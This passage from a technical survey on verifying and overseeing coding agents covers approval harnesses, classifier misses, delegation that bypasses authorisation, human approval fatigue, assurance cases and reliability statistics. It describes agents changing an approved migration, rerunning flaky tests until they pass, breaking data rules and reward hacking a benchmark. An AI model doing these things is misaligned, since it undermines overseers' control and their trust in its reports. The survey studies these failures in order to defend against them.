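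The difference probably depends on whether there is a safe way to reach the goal. Every dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext combines a legitimate operation with a separate harmful one, so an agent that learns why its command failed can do the legitimate part another way. In one task, the user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also drops three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. In SABER, by contrast, about a third of the tasks explicitly request something that the project's state shows is dangerous. In some of these, the agent may do best to ask the user, even though that counts as not finishing the task.

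## Approval, review and handover between people and agents

When an approver blocks a command, the agent may ask the user what to do next, as some agents did on SABER. The user's answer is a safeguard only if the user looked at what they were agreeing to and the agent then does exactly that. A program can check much of whether the agent complied, but measuring how well users review what they approve requires experiments, surveys and usage records.

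### Six rules for a collaborating agent

"Works well with others" is too vague to check, but six narrower rules cover much of what developers mean by it:

| The agent | Evidence of a violation | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| asks when a request has materially different readings | Plausible readings give different results, and the agent picked one without asking | Partly: a program can find differing results, but a person must say whether the difference matters |
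| stays within scope | A changed file or an outside effect that the task did not need | Yes for a list of permitted files and services, no for whether an edit was necessary |
| acts only on an approval that covers this action in this state | The action or the state differs from what the person approved | Yes, if the harness records exactly what the person approved |
| stops when interrupted | A tool call starts after the interruption, or a process that the agent started keeps running | Yes, from the harness's log and the list of running processes |
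| preserves a colleague's concurrent edits | The agent overwrites a version of a file that it never read | Yes for lost text, only partly for edits that conflict in meaning |
| reports truthfully what it did and tested | A statement in the report contradicts the trajectory | Yes for statements in a fixed form, no for misleading omissions |

The rule about asking depends on what "materially" means. Ten versions of the sessions job may differ in whether they keep session C and in how they word a log message. A tool like TiCoder can find inputs on which the versions differ, but it can't identify which differences the developer cares about.

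The rule on interruptions is a safety property, which temporal logic can express as

G(interrupt → (¬act W resume)).

Here *act* is the start of any tool call and *resume* is the user's permission to continue. A harness can enforce this by refusing new calls. Handling a command that is already running is harder. If the user interrupts while a command is restructuring a table, killing the command may leave the table half converted, unless the database can roll the change back. The team must decide in advance which commands should stop at once and which should finish first.

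To protect a colleague's edits, the harness can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever a file's content does, for each file the agent reads. Suppose the agent reads the settings file at 10:00, a colleague corrects it at 10:02, and the agent tries to save its own version at 10:05. The fingerprints no longer match, so the harness refuses the write and the agent has to read the file again. Comparing fingerprints can't detect conflicts between different files. If the colleague instead renames a function in another file, and the deletion job calls that function, both edits survive but the job no longer works, which tests may reveal.

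The simplest way to keep reports truthful is to take facts from the harness, where it has them, rather than from the model. When the agent hands over its work, the harness can list the changed files, every test run with its result, the commands it blocked and the approvals the agent used. The model then writes only the explanation. If the agent reran an unreliable test five times until it passed, the list shows all five runs, although a reader still has to notice them.

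Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scores rather than rules. One score, steerability, is the expected similarity between what an agent does after a user intervenes and a reference trajectory that carries out the intended change. This score helps compare agents, but someone has to supply the reference trajectories, and an agent can score well on average despite ignoring an interruption.

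### A migration that changes after approval

Suppose the agent working on the sessions job writes a *migration*, a script that changes the database schema, to add an index on the expiry time. The developer reads the script and approves it. Before applying it, the agent notices that some sessions have no expiry time. It edits the script to also set missing expiry times to the current time and make the column mandatory, then applies it to the team's test database. Session C, which should never expire, has now expired. If the team deploys the migration, real visitors' sessions with no expiry time will expire too.

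The earlier rule for schema changes was ∀m: ¬apply(m) W approve(m). If *m* is only the name of the file, the agent has kept the rule. The approval therefore needs to include the content *c* of the migration and the state *s* in which it will run:

∀m, c, s: ¬apply(m, c, s) W approve(m, c, s).

| Step | Event | Approval by file name | Approval by name, content and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes migration m with content c₁ | None yet | None yet |
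| 2 | The developer approves it in state s₁ | Covers m | Covers (m, c₁, s₁) |
| 3 | The agent edits the file, so its content is now c₂ | Still covers m | Does not cover (m, c₂, s₁) |
| 4 | The agent tries to apply m | Harness allows it | Harness blocks it and asks again |

*c* would be a fingerprint of the script and any project code it imports, while *s* would identify the database and its current schema version. If the agent tries to run the unchanged script on a different database, *c* still matches but *s* doesn't, so the harness blocks the run.

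The team has to choose how much to include in the state. If *s* leaves out the schema version, an approval may stay valid after a colleague changes the same table. If *s* includes the number of rows, every new login invalidates the approval, and the developer gets another prompt about a script that hasn't changed.

The harness has to apply the same copy of the file that it fingerprinted, because another process could change the file between the check and the execution. It also has to mark each approval as used. An old approval normally stops matching once the migration changes the schema version, but it would match again if someone rolled the migration back.

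An approver that infers permission from the conversation has to judge what the developer meant, which comparing fingerprints does not require. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its classifier occurred in making this judgement. In some cases, the classifier took approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for a new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The risk is real, since the company's log of past incidents includes agents attempting migrations against a production database.

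If the main agent hands the migration to a second agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier at the handover, while it can still detect that the agent rather than the user chose the action. With stored approvals, an agent can't create permission by delegating, because only a person's answer can create an approval record.

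None of this establishes that the developer read the script in step 2.

### How carefully people approve

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review is therefore a weak predictor of whether a developer reads commands carefully.

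Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

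Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were an exception. They less often approved four types of action without scrutiny, including changes to database and production configurations. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to look at, although the survey can't show that inspecting them causes the difference.

These figures describe self-reported habits, not observed errors. Approving a familiar command quickly can be sensible, and the survey didn't ask which actions the developers had already allowed in their settings. The sample also isn't representative. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions, excluding many because they were completed suspiciously fast. They recruited 124 of the remaining respondents through social media and referrals, mainly LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants.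 Almost two-thirds lived in the United States. The main estimates pointed in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which is some reassurance.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if only 3 per cent deserved refusal. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

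Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts in the same experiment in which its classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted commands. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

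In this test, a person would have added little as a second check, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with its classifier. Developers probably take more care with their own databases, but the drop over a session suggests that extra prompts make people less careful.

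Experienced users seem to rely less on approval prompts and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic studied this in a February 2026 report. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same report, puts the figure at over 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent.

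The two trends fit together, since someone who no longer sees prompts can intervene only by interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the report, cautions that part of the change may be people adjusting the default settings to their taste. Watching a whole run may well be better supervision than answering isolated prompts. However, a person can interrupt a command only if they are watching and it runs slowly enough, and a command that drops a table can finish in a few milliseconds.

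### What asking achieves

Developers in the survey intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34 per cent). More than half wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much clarifying questions help. They built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a language model that had the full requirements. Another model checked every answer before the agent saw it. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and a task counted as solved only if all acceptance tests passed.

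| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

When it could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, solved 67 per cent. Asking has a large benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that agents ask when they should, because the instructions told them to clarify important details. Some of the benefit comes from learning how the tests will call the program and what output format they require. An agent that has to guess these details can fail even if it understands the client's purpose.

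Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents had understood the answers by asking each one about the requirements in a separate run that started from the same conversation. Depending on the model, the agents got 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the initially hidden requirements wrong even though the client had fully explained them. For 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the tests for it. Asking an agent to restate the task will therefore catch some misunderstandings, but developers still need to test the code even when the restatement is correct.

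Real clients don't reveal everything at the start. In the original Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69 per cent of these later requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents with a simulated user who reveals requirements gradually and criticises the work in progress. The agents recovered most of the user's goals, but they forgot earlier requirements and introduced bugs as the feedback accumulated. *SWE-Together* (2026) reconstructs 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions and counts how often a simulated user has to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally solved more tasks and needed fewer corrections.

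Studies with real developers are rarer and smaller. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft employees using the Cursor agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. The participants abandoned four issues for outside reasons and were satisfied with the result on 16 of the other 29. Those who divided an issue into steps did better than those who gave the agent the whole issue at once, but they also wrote more prompts (11 per issue instead of 7) and read the existing code themselves more often, so the study can't separate the effect of dividing the issue from the effect of the extra effort.

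In the same study, the agent changed code after 38 per cent of prompts that did not ask for changes. One participant was pleased that it had anticipated the next step, while another had to reject the change. Participants stopped the agent early in only 11 per cent of prompts, preferring to correct its work afterwards. These figures are mostly of historical interest because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, but the disagreement over unrequested changes shows why a machine can't settle every question of scope.

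### Why simulated users are poor stand-ins

Simulated users let researchers repeat an experiment hundreds of times, but they don't behave much like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all the details at once, rarely seemed unsure and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

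The choice of simulator also affects the results. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent solved 67.0 per cent of retail tasks when one model simulated the customer and 75.9 per cent when another did. In a separate comparison with real people on 18 of the tasks, the agent succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of American participants on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs, and with 30.8 per cent on tasks it had failed in all five. Chance probably explains some of the difference on the failed tasks, because the researchers had selected them for those failures. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent), and the simulation was a less accurate predictor of its success with the first group.

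Both studies concern customer service, so their numbers don't transfer to programming, but *SWE-Clar* probably errs in the same direction. Its client answers every question from a complete list of requirements, and another model checks each draft answer first. A real client might not know all the answers. Such benchmarks are better for comparing agents than for predicting how a particular team will do.

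### Earlier formal models of human-agent teams

Researchers were building formal models of human-machine teams well before coding agents existed. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes two main approaches, modelling the tasks an operator visibly carries out and modelling the operator's thinking. Brahms, a language developed at NASA, represents people, robots and software as agents with beliefs and rules for acting on them. In *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, Stocker (2013) gave Brahms a formal semantics and translated its models into the input language of the model checker SPIN.

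Webster, Dennis and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, used this translation for an astronaut who works with a robotic rover. One requirement was that the rover always helps with construction:

G(B_astronaut(construct) → F B_rover(assist)).

B marks what an agent believes about its own goals. The property requires that whenever the astronaut intends to build something, the rover eventually forms the goal of assisting. SPIN explored about 1.2 million states in 32 seconds and found no violation. The researchers had first tried a 12-hour working day, but that model was too large to check in a reasonable time, so they shortened the day to five hours.

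The proof covers only people who behave like the astronaut in the model, who chooses from a fixed list of activities and announces each choice to the rover. The model gives every activity a probability of 25 per cent, but the exact number doesn't affect the proof because the model checker examines every possible choice. Stocker acknowledges that people can be unpredictable and irrational, so no model is guaranteed to represent them, and that the results hold for people who act rationally and in ways typical of the scenario.

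Later projects have tried to test such assumptions instead of relying on them. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes how researchers combined model checking with simulations and experiments in their work on a robot that hands objects to a factory worker. If the three disagree, at least one of the models or experiments needs correcting.

Verification of a coding agent can avoid most assumptions about people by letting the modelled developer approve, refuse, edit any file or interrupt, at any moment and in any order. The approval rule for migrations can still hold, because the harness blocks any script that doesn't match its approval, whatever the developer does. Proving that no harmful migration ever runs would require assuming that developers refuse harmful migrations when asked, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

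### Reviewing everything or reviewing intent and exceptions

Many teams treat human review as the final safeguard, with good reason. People know things about a project that nobody has written down, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed every test.

However, 69 per cent of respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code that agents write. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Osmani observes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that checking is coming to rely less on the person and more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. Wang and colleagues object that if the agent wrote the tests, the developer has to check those too, so relying on them doesn't reduce the developer's work.

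The evidence supports dropping routine prompts but keeping human review of important decisions. METR's maintainers found real faults when they reviewed a complete change, whereas Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command they saw among dozens of others. A person who answers three questions about the sessions job will probably think harder about each than one who answers two hundred. Developers already seem to pay more attention to intent, judging by how often they reject plans.

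When people review only exceptions, they never see a fault that no test, monitor or classifier flags. Teams can carefully review a random sample of the unflagged changes, but this is better for estimating how many faults get through than for stopping them. If 10 of 200 unflagged changes are faulty and the team reviews 10 at random, it has only about a 41 per cent chance of seeing even one faulty change. Reviewers may also lose practice. Wu and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's warning from 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice its operators get at catching the failures that remain.

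Developers' conditions for giving agents more freedom fit a combination of both views. Of the 175 who answered an open question, 66 per cent wanted more reliable work, 35 per cent wanted to see what the agent does and why, 34 per cent wanted firm limits on what it can do, and 19 per cent wanted to be able to contain or undo its mistakes. At least one of the last three was mentioned by 59 per cent. Yet only 20 per cent of all respondents said they log or audit their agents' actions.

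Teams also need to set the rules together. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy agents received, while differences between activities such as testing and security work explained 2.1 per cent, so personal habit seems to matter more than the type of work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. For the sessions job, a team could let the agent search, edit and run tests without asking, but require a person to decide what a blank expiry time means, approve the exact content of any migration, and approve merging the query that deletes records.

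## Combining the evidence into a case for relying on an agent

Suppose the team lets the agent merge the sessions change itself, without anyone reading the code line by line. The team has a proof, test results, a record of blocked actions and some approvals, each of which supports a different statement. An *assurance case* combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, and gives evidence for each step.

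The method of building such a case comes from safety engineering, and *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) recommends it for software agents. A case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. These smallest claims are the leaves of the argument. Anything the argument needs but no evidence supports is an assumption.

### A small case for the sessions job

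The main claim could be: "If the agent merges this commit, the nightly job will delete all expired sessions and no others, and the agent kept the repository's rules while writing it." Assume that the team has moved the selection rule into a separate component that a program verifier can check. The argument then has seven leaves:

| Leaf | Status | Evidence | What else could reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
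| A session with a blank expiry time never expires | Trusted | The author of the login code confirmed an example | Nothing in the case |
| The selection function returns exactly the unexpired sessions | Proved | The verifier's result for this commit | Tests of the whole job |
| The rest of the job deletes exactly the sessions that the function leaves out | Measured | No error on 300 generated tables | A backup, but only after the damage |
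| The production clock agrees with the stored expiry times | Trusted | The administrator's word | Nothing in the case |
| The tests passed on exactly the files in this commit | Enforced | The harness compared fingerprints | A new test run after the merge |
| A person approved any schema change in its exact form | Enforced | The harness's approval record | The database's migration history |
| No command from the agent reached the production database | Enforced | The sandbox's network rules | The database's connection log |

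The claim depends on all seven leaves, but most have some backup. For example, if a bug made the verifier accept a faulty function, the generated tables would probably expose the fault.

None of the other evidence checks the assumption that the clock is correct. If the clock is off by two hours, as in the earlier example, the job logs visitors out early and the claim is false. The tests still pass, the proof remains valid because it covers whatever time the function receives, and the harness correctly reports that the agent kept every rule. A mistake about blank expiry times would be just as hard to notice but less harmful, since the job would only keep records it should have deleted.

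Three leaves depend on the harness, so one bug there could invalidate all three.

The table also omits the case where a visitor extends a session after the function has selected the remaining records but before the query deletes the others. Unless the query checks the expiry time again, it deletes a session that is no longer expired, even though all seven leaves are true. Winikoff gives a similar example, an informal proof that a robot always clears its grid of rubbish. When he ran the program from 35.8 million starting configurations, some runs looped forever and others stopped with rubbish still on the grid. The proof depended on the unstated assumption that the robot's information about the grid was accurate.

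In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to two gaps that a proof leaves open: between the written requirements and what people intend, and between the model of the environment and the real world. In one of their examples, an agent told to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, achieved about six times the throughput by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its clients send. Agents reviewing the work with the same requirements and test data could miss the problem too.

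The missing evidence has to come from outside. To check the clock, the team could run the job for a week in a mode that only lists the sessions it would delete. If the list includes sessions that the application still accepts as valid, something is wrong. This test would give the team measurements for a leaf they had previously taken on trust. Krentsel and colleagues recommend such shadow runs before a gradual release, and monitors that keep checking the assumptions afterwards.

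An agent could also draft the case. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy et al., 2026) proposes that agents deliver a structured rationale with their code. The user gets the rationale's claims as a checklist, and software can check some of them. This could save work, but an agent that overlooked the clock while writing the code will probably overlook it in the rationale too.

### Tying the evidence to one change

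A test log supports the case only if it belongs to the commit that the agent is about to merge. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a proposal from September 2026, sets out conditions that turn an agent's output into an authorised change. Applied to a test log, they are roughly these:

1. **Present.** The log exists.
2. **Complete.** It names the commit, the command and the result.
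3. **Sufficient.** It supports the property that the claim needs.
4. **Admissible.** It matches this exact commit and the rules now in force, and nothing it depends on has changed.
5. **Eligible.** Every required claim has such evidence, and all approvals and exceptions are valid.
6. **Authorised.** Immediately before the merge, software checks the commit's fingerprint, the rules and the approvals once more.

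For the third condition, the team decides in advance which properties each source of evidence can establish. If an evidence item *e* comes from a source with the permitted properties Cap(source(*e*)), then

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)).

A test run can never count as human approval, whatever the log contains. A claim fails if any of the evidence contradicts it. If an agent reruns an unreliable test until it passes, the earlier failures still block the merge.

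The result is a *gate receipt*, a record of the decision and the reasons for it. If someone with authority waives a requirement, the receipt records "waived" instead of "pass". Koch also grades how independent a check is on a five-level scale, from an agent checking its own work to a review by a separate organisation. Using a different prompt or model for a second model call isn't enough to reach the top two grades.

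Many of the tools already exist. SLSA provenance records which source and build process produced a program, in-toto records the steps of a software supply chain, and Sigstore provides signatures. A valid signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the test was adequate. Koch's reference software passes its own tests, but there is no evidence yet that the scheme reduces defects in practice.

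Many teams would have little to put in such a record. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, only 38 per cent relied on automated tests or integration checks when reviewing an agent's code.

### The arithmetic of clean runs

The sessions case concerns a single commit. To let the agent merge small changes routinely, the team needs a claim about the agent itself, and most of the evidence for that claim comes from measurement.

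If an agent fails with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. One failure would raise it to about 1.6 per cent. To support a claim of 0.1 per cent, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

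Small risks add up within a run. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 50 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 changes to large codebases, the median run took 33 steps with GPT-6 Astra and 160 with Claude Opus 5.5 (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026). At the same risk per step, the chance of at least one violation would be 3.2 per cent over 33 steps and 14.8 per cent over 160.

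Success rates shrink in the same way. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

All these figures assume that runs are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the 300 clean runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and whether the agent fails depends only on the task. The team then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. Dependence can also make an agent look more consistent than the formula suggests. If an agent with a 90 per cent success rate always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, eight attempts at one randomly chosen task will all succeed 90 per cent of the time.

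### Running the same agent again

Real agents fall between these extremes. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 per cent of its runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have been expected to earn full credit at least once on about 79 tasks and all five times on almost none. The actual numbers were 47 and 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on only 36 tasks, but all five times on 15.

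The better model therefore depends on how a team uses the output. A team that can reliably pick out a correct attempt benefits from Claude Opus 5.5's wider range, while a team that merges the first attempt is better served by GPT-6 Astra's consistency. The tasks were chosen to be hard for current models, so the low success rates don't carry over to everyday work. Attempts that hit a step or output limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, were discarded and rerun, though a team would count them as failures.

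Other studies from 2026 found similar inconsistency:

- In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a mid-range model produced almost the same overall score each time. Yet the model passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others.
- In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.
- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when a task counted as solved only if all three attempts passed, instead of at least one.

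A stable average can evidently hide a lot of variation on individual tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this variation separately from the success rate. If an agent succeeds on task *t* in a share p̂ₜ of its runs, its consistency over *T* tasks is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. It also scores 1 if the agent fails all five, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Across 15 models released over about two years, consistency remained low, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Neither benchmark involved software maintenance, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the trend may not hold for current coding agents.

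In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Scores varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparing two combinations on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores. A team that picks the best result without first checking for violations would therefore probably pick one that broke the rules.

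In the same study, the improved programs kept only a third of their advantage over the original when tested on flights from a later year. An agent's failure rate may likewise change when it moves from a benchmark to a company's own repository, which has different conventions and less documentation. Running the benchmark more times cannot correct for this.

### What to recheck after an update

Different updates invalidate different parts of a case.

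| What changed | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Failure rates measured with the old model | Proofs and tests of existing code, and limits that the harness enforces |
| The harness | Failure rates, and tests of blocking, approvals and logging | Proofs and tests of existing code |
| The rules | Compliance checks and approvals made under the old rules | Proofs whose specification hasn't changed |
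| The repository | Proofs and tests of the changed code and everything that depends on it, and approvals tied to the old state | Tests of the harness's limits |
| The production environment | Assumptions about the clock, the database and the workload | Proofs, as statements about the code, and records of what the agent did |

Almost all of the sessions case would still hold if the model changed, because most of its evidence is about the commit rather than the agent that wrote it. But the team's permission for the agent to merge other changes would no longer be justified, because it depends on rates measured with the old model.

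Koch adds that if nobody knows everything a piece of evidence depends on, the team should recheck more rather than assume that nothing relevant has changed. Koch also says that a team may not relax a rule to pass a change that has just failed it, because new rules apply only to later changes. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) covers the related problem of selecting which evidence from earlier runs still supports a new task and which the agent must produce again.

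Teams may not know when a model has changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but note that the software behind a hosted model can change at any time. Regular test runs reliably catch only large changes. A batch of 30 runs has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure if the failure rate rises to 10 per cent, but only a 60 per cent chance if it rises to 3 per cent.

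### How safety standards treat tools that write code

Aircraft and car manufacturers used code generators long before language models existed. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recognises DO-178C as an acceptable standard for airborne software and DO-330 for the tools used to develop it. Under DO-178C, a tool needs *qualification*, meaning evidence that it is dependable enough for its purpose, if it replaces or automates a step and nobody verifies its output. The five qualification levels depend on how developers use the tool and what harm its errors could do. *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), a page by the development-tool maker TASKING, summarises the principle as dependability in proportion to risk.

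Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, manufacturers similarly assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch the error. If that likelihood is high, the tool needs no qualification.

Both standards therefore allow the use of an unqualified coding agent if everything it produces is verified by other means. An unreliable model can write proofs for a reliable checker for the same reason. If the agent's code is merged without such verification, the agent itself needs qualification, for which it is poorly suited. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, points out that AI output is probabilistic while qualification expects predictable tools. The slides conclude that a human must remain in the loop until the standard changes. *Tool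 Qualification for AI*, an unsigned guide, lists model updates and versioning as further difficulties.

New standards are being developed. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft of ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI, an aviation standard (ED-324/ARP6983) planned for the end of 2026, and a third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, open for comments. The ISO draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools comes closest to a rule for coding agents.

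*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes an assistant for automotive C and C++ code with a separate "verify" tool that developers can run on any code. In a two-week pilot at the supplier AUMOVIO, developers reported using this tool more than the ones for generating and editing code, including on code they had written themselves. This shows that developers want such checks, but not how many faults the checks find.

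### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence in their review with GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how certain a finding is. Of nine main claims about specifying, verifying and controlling agents, they rated two "Moderate", seven "Very Low" and none "High". A "Very Low" rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one.

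Neither of the two better-supported claims gives much reason to rely on an agent. One is that no agent scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that models translate English into temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90 per cent of the time, but a formula with correct syntax may not mean what the English does.

Dantas and colleagues lowered ratings mostly because a claim rested on a single study, came from a narrow or simulated setting, or lacked released code or repeated runs. Their scale was fairly generous because every claim started at "High", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". They suggest that stricter readers lower each rating by one level. The review's own weaknesses are that one person selected the studies, the search took ten days in May 2026, and 15 of the 38 studies had not been peer-reviewed. The ratings also leave out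 everything published since.

GRADE works better for rating measured figures than guarantees. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed settings is rated "Very Low", partly because few studies support it. But if a monitor provably blocks every call that breaks a rule, repeating the experiment adds little evidence. The low ratings seem fair for claims about how often agents fail, finish safely or recover from a block. For these, a team should measure its own agent on its own tasks rather than copy a published percentage into its case.

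### Requiring proof or accepting mixed evidence

One argument for requiring proof is that testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the formula for clean runs, showing that a system meets this target by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

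Proofs also combine better than tests. Winikoff points out that testing two steps separately reveals little about the sequence, because the first step may produce situations in which nobody tested the second. Proofs of the two steps combine into a proof of the sequence if the first guarantees what the second assumes. Reward hacking strengthens the argument for proofs, since an agent that does it exploits whatever the tests fail to check.

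Supporters of mixed evidence reply that many failures are of kinds that no proof covers. Winikoff cites an analysis of about 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992, which attributed more than 90 per cent to faulty interaction between people and computers and no more than 3 per cent to software bugs. These figures show that correct code is only part of a safe system, but not that proof is unimportant. They are old, and bugs may have caused few deaths partly because engineers checked critical software so carefully.

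The other objection is that gathering the evidence takes too much effort. Both Winikoff and Krentsel et al. want the strength of the evidence to match the risk. A spelling correction on a help page doesn't need a formal proof, and a team that demanded one would soon stop using the process. In some projects, even reading the code is unrealistic. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a production healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and relied on an agent to write it. She had to depend on other checks, including reviews by agents.

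Proportionate evidence is the better general policy, because the two trusted leaves of the sessions case show that even a small change depends on things nobody can prove. But teams shouldn't use this policy as an excuse to rely on tests wherever they are convenient. When the required property fits in a few lines and the code is self-contained, a proof now takes so little effort that a team should have a reason for omitting it. If a failure would be catastrophic or irreversible, a few hundred clean runs are not enough, and the team needs a proof, an enforced limit or a person who makes the decision. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.
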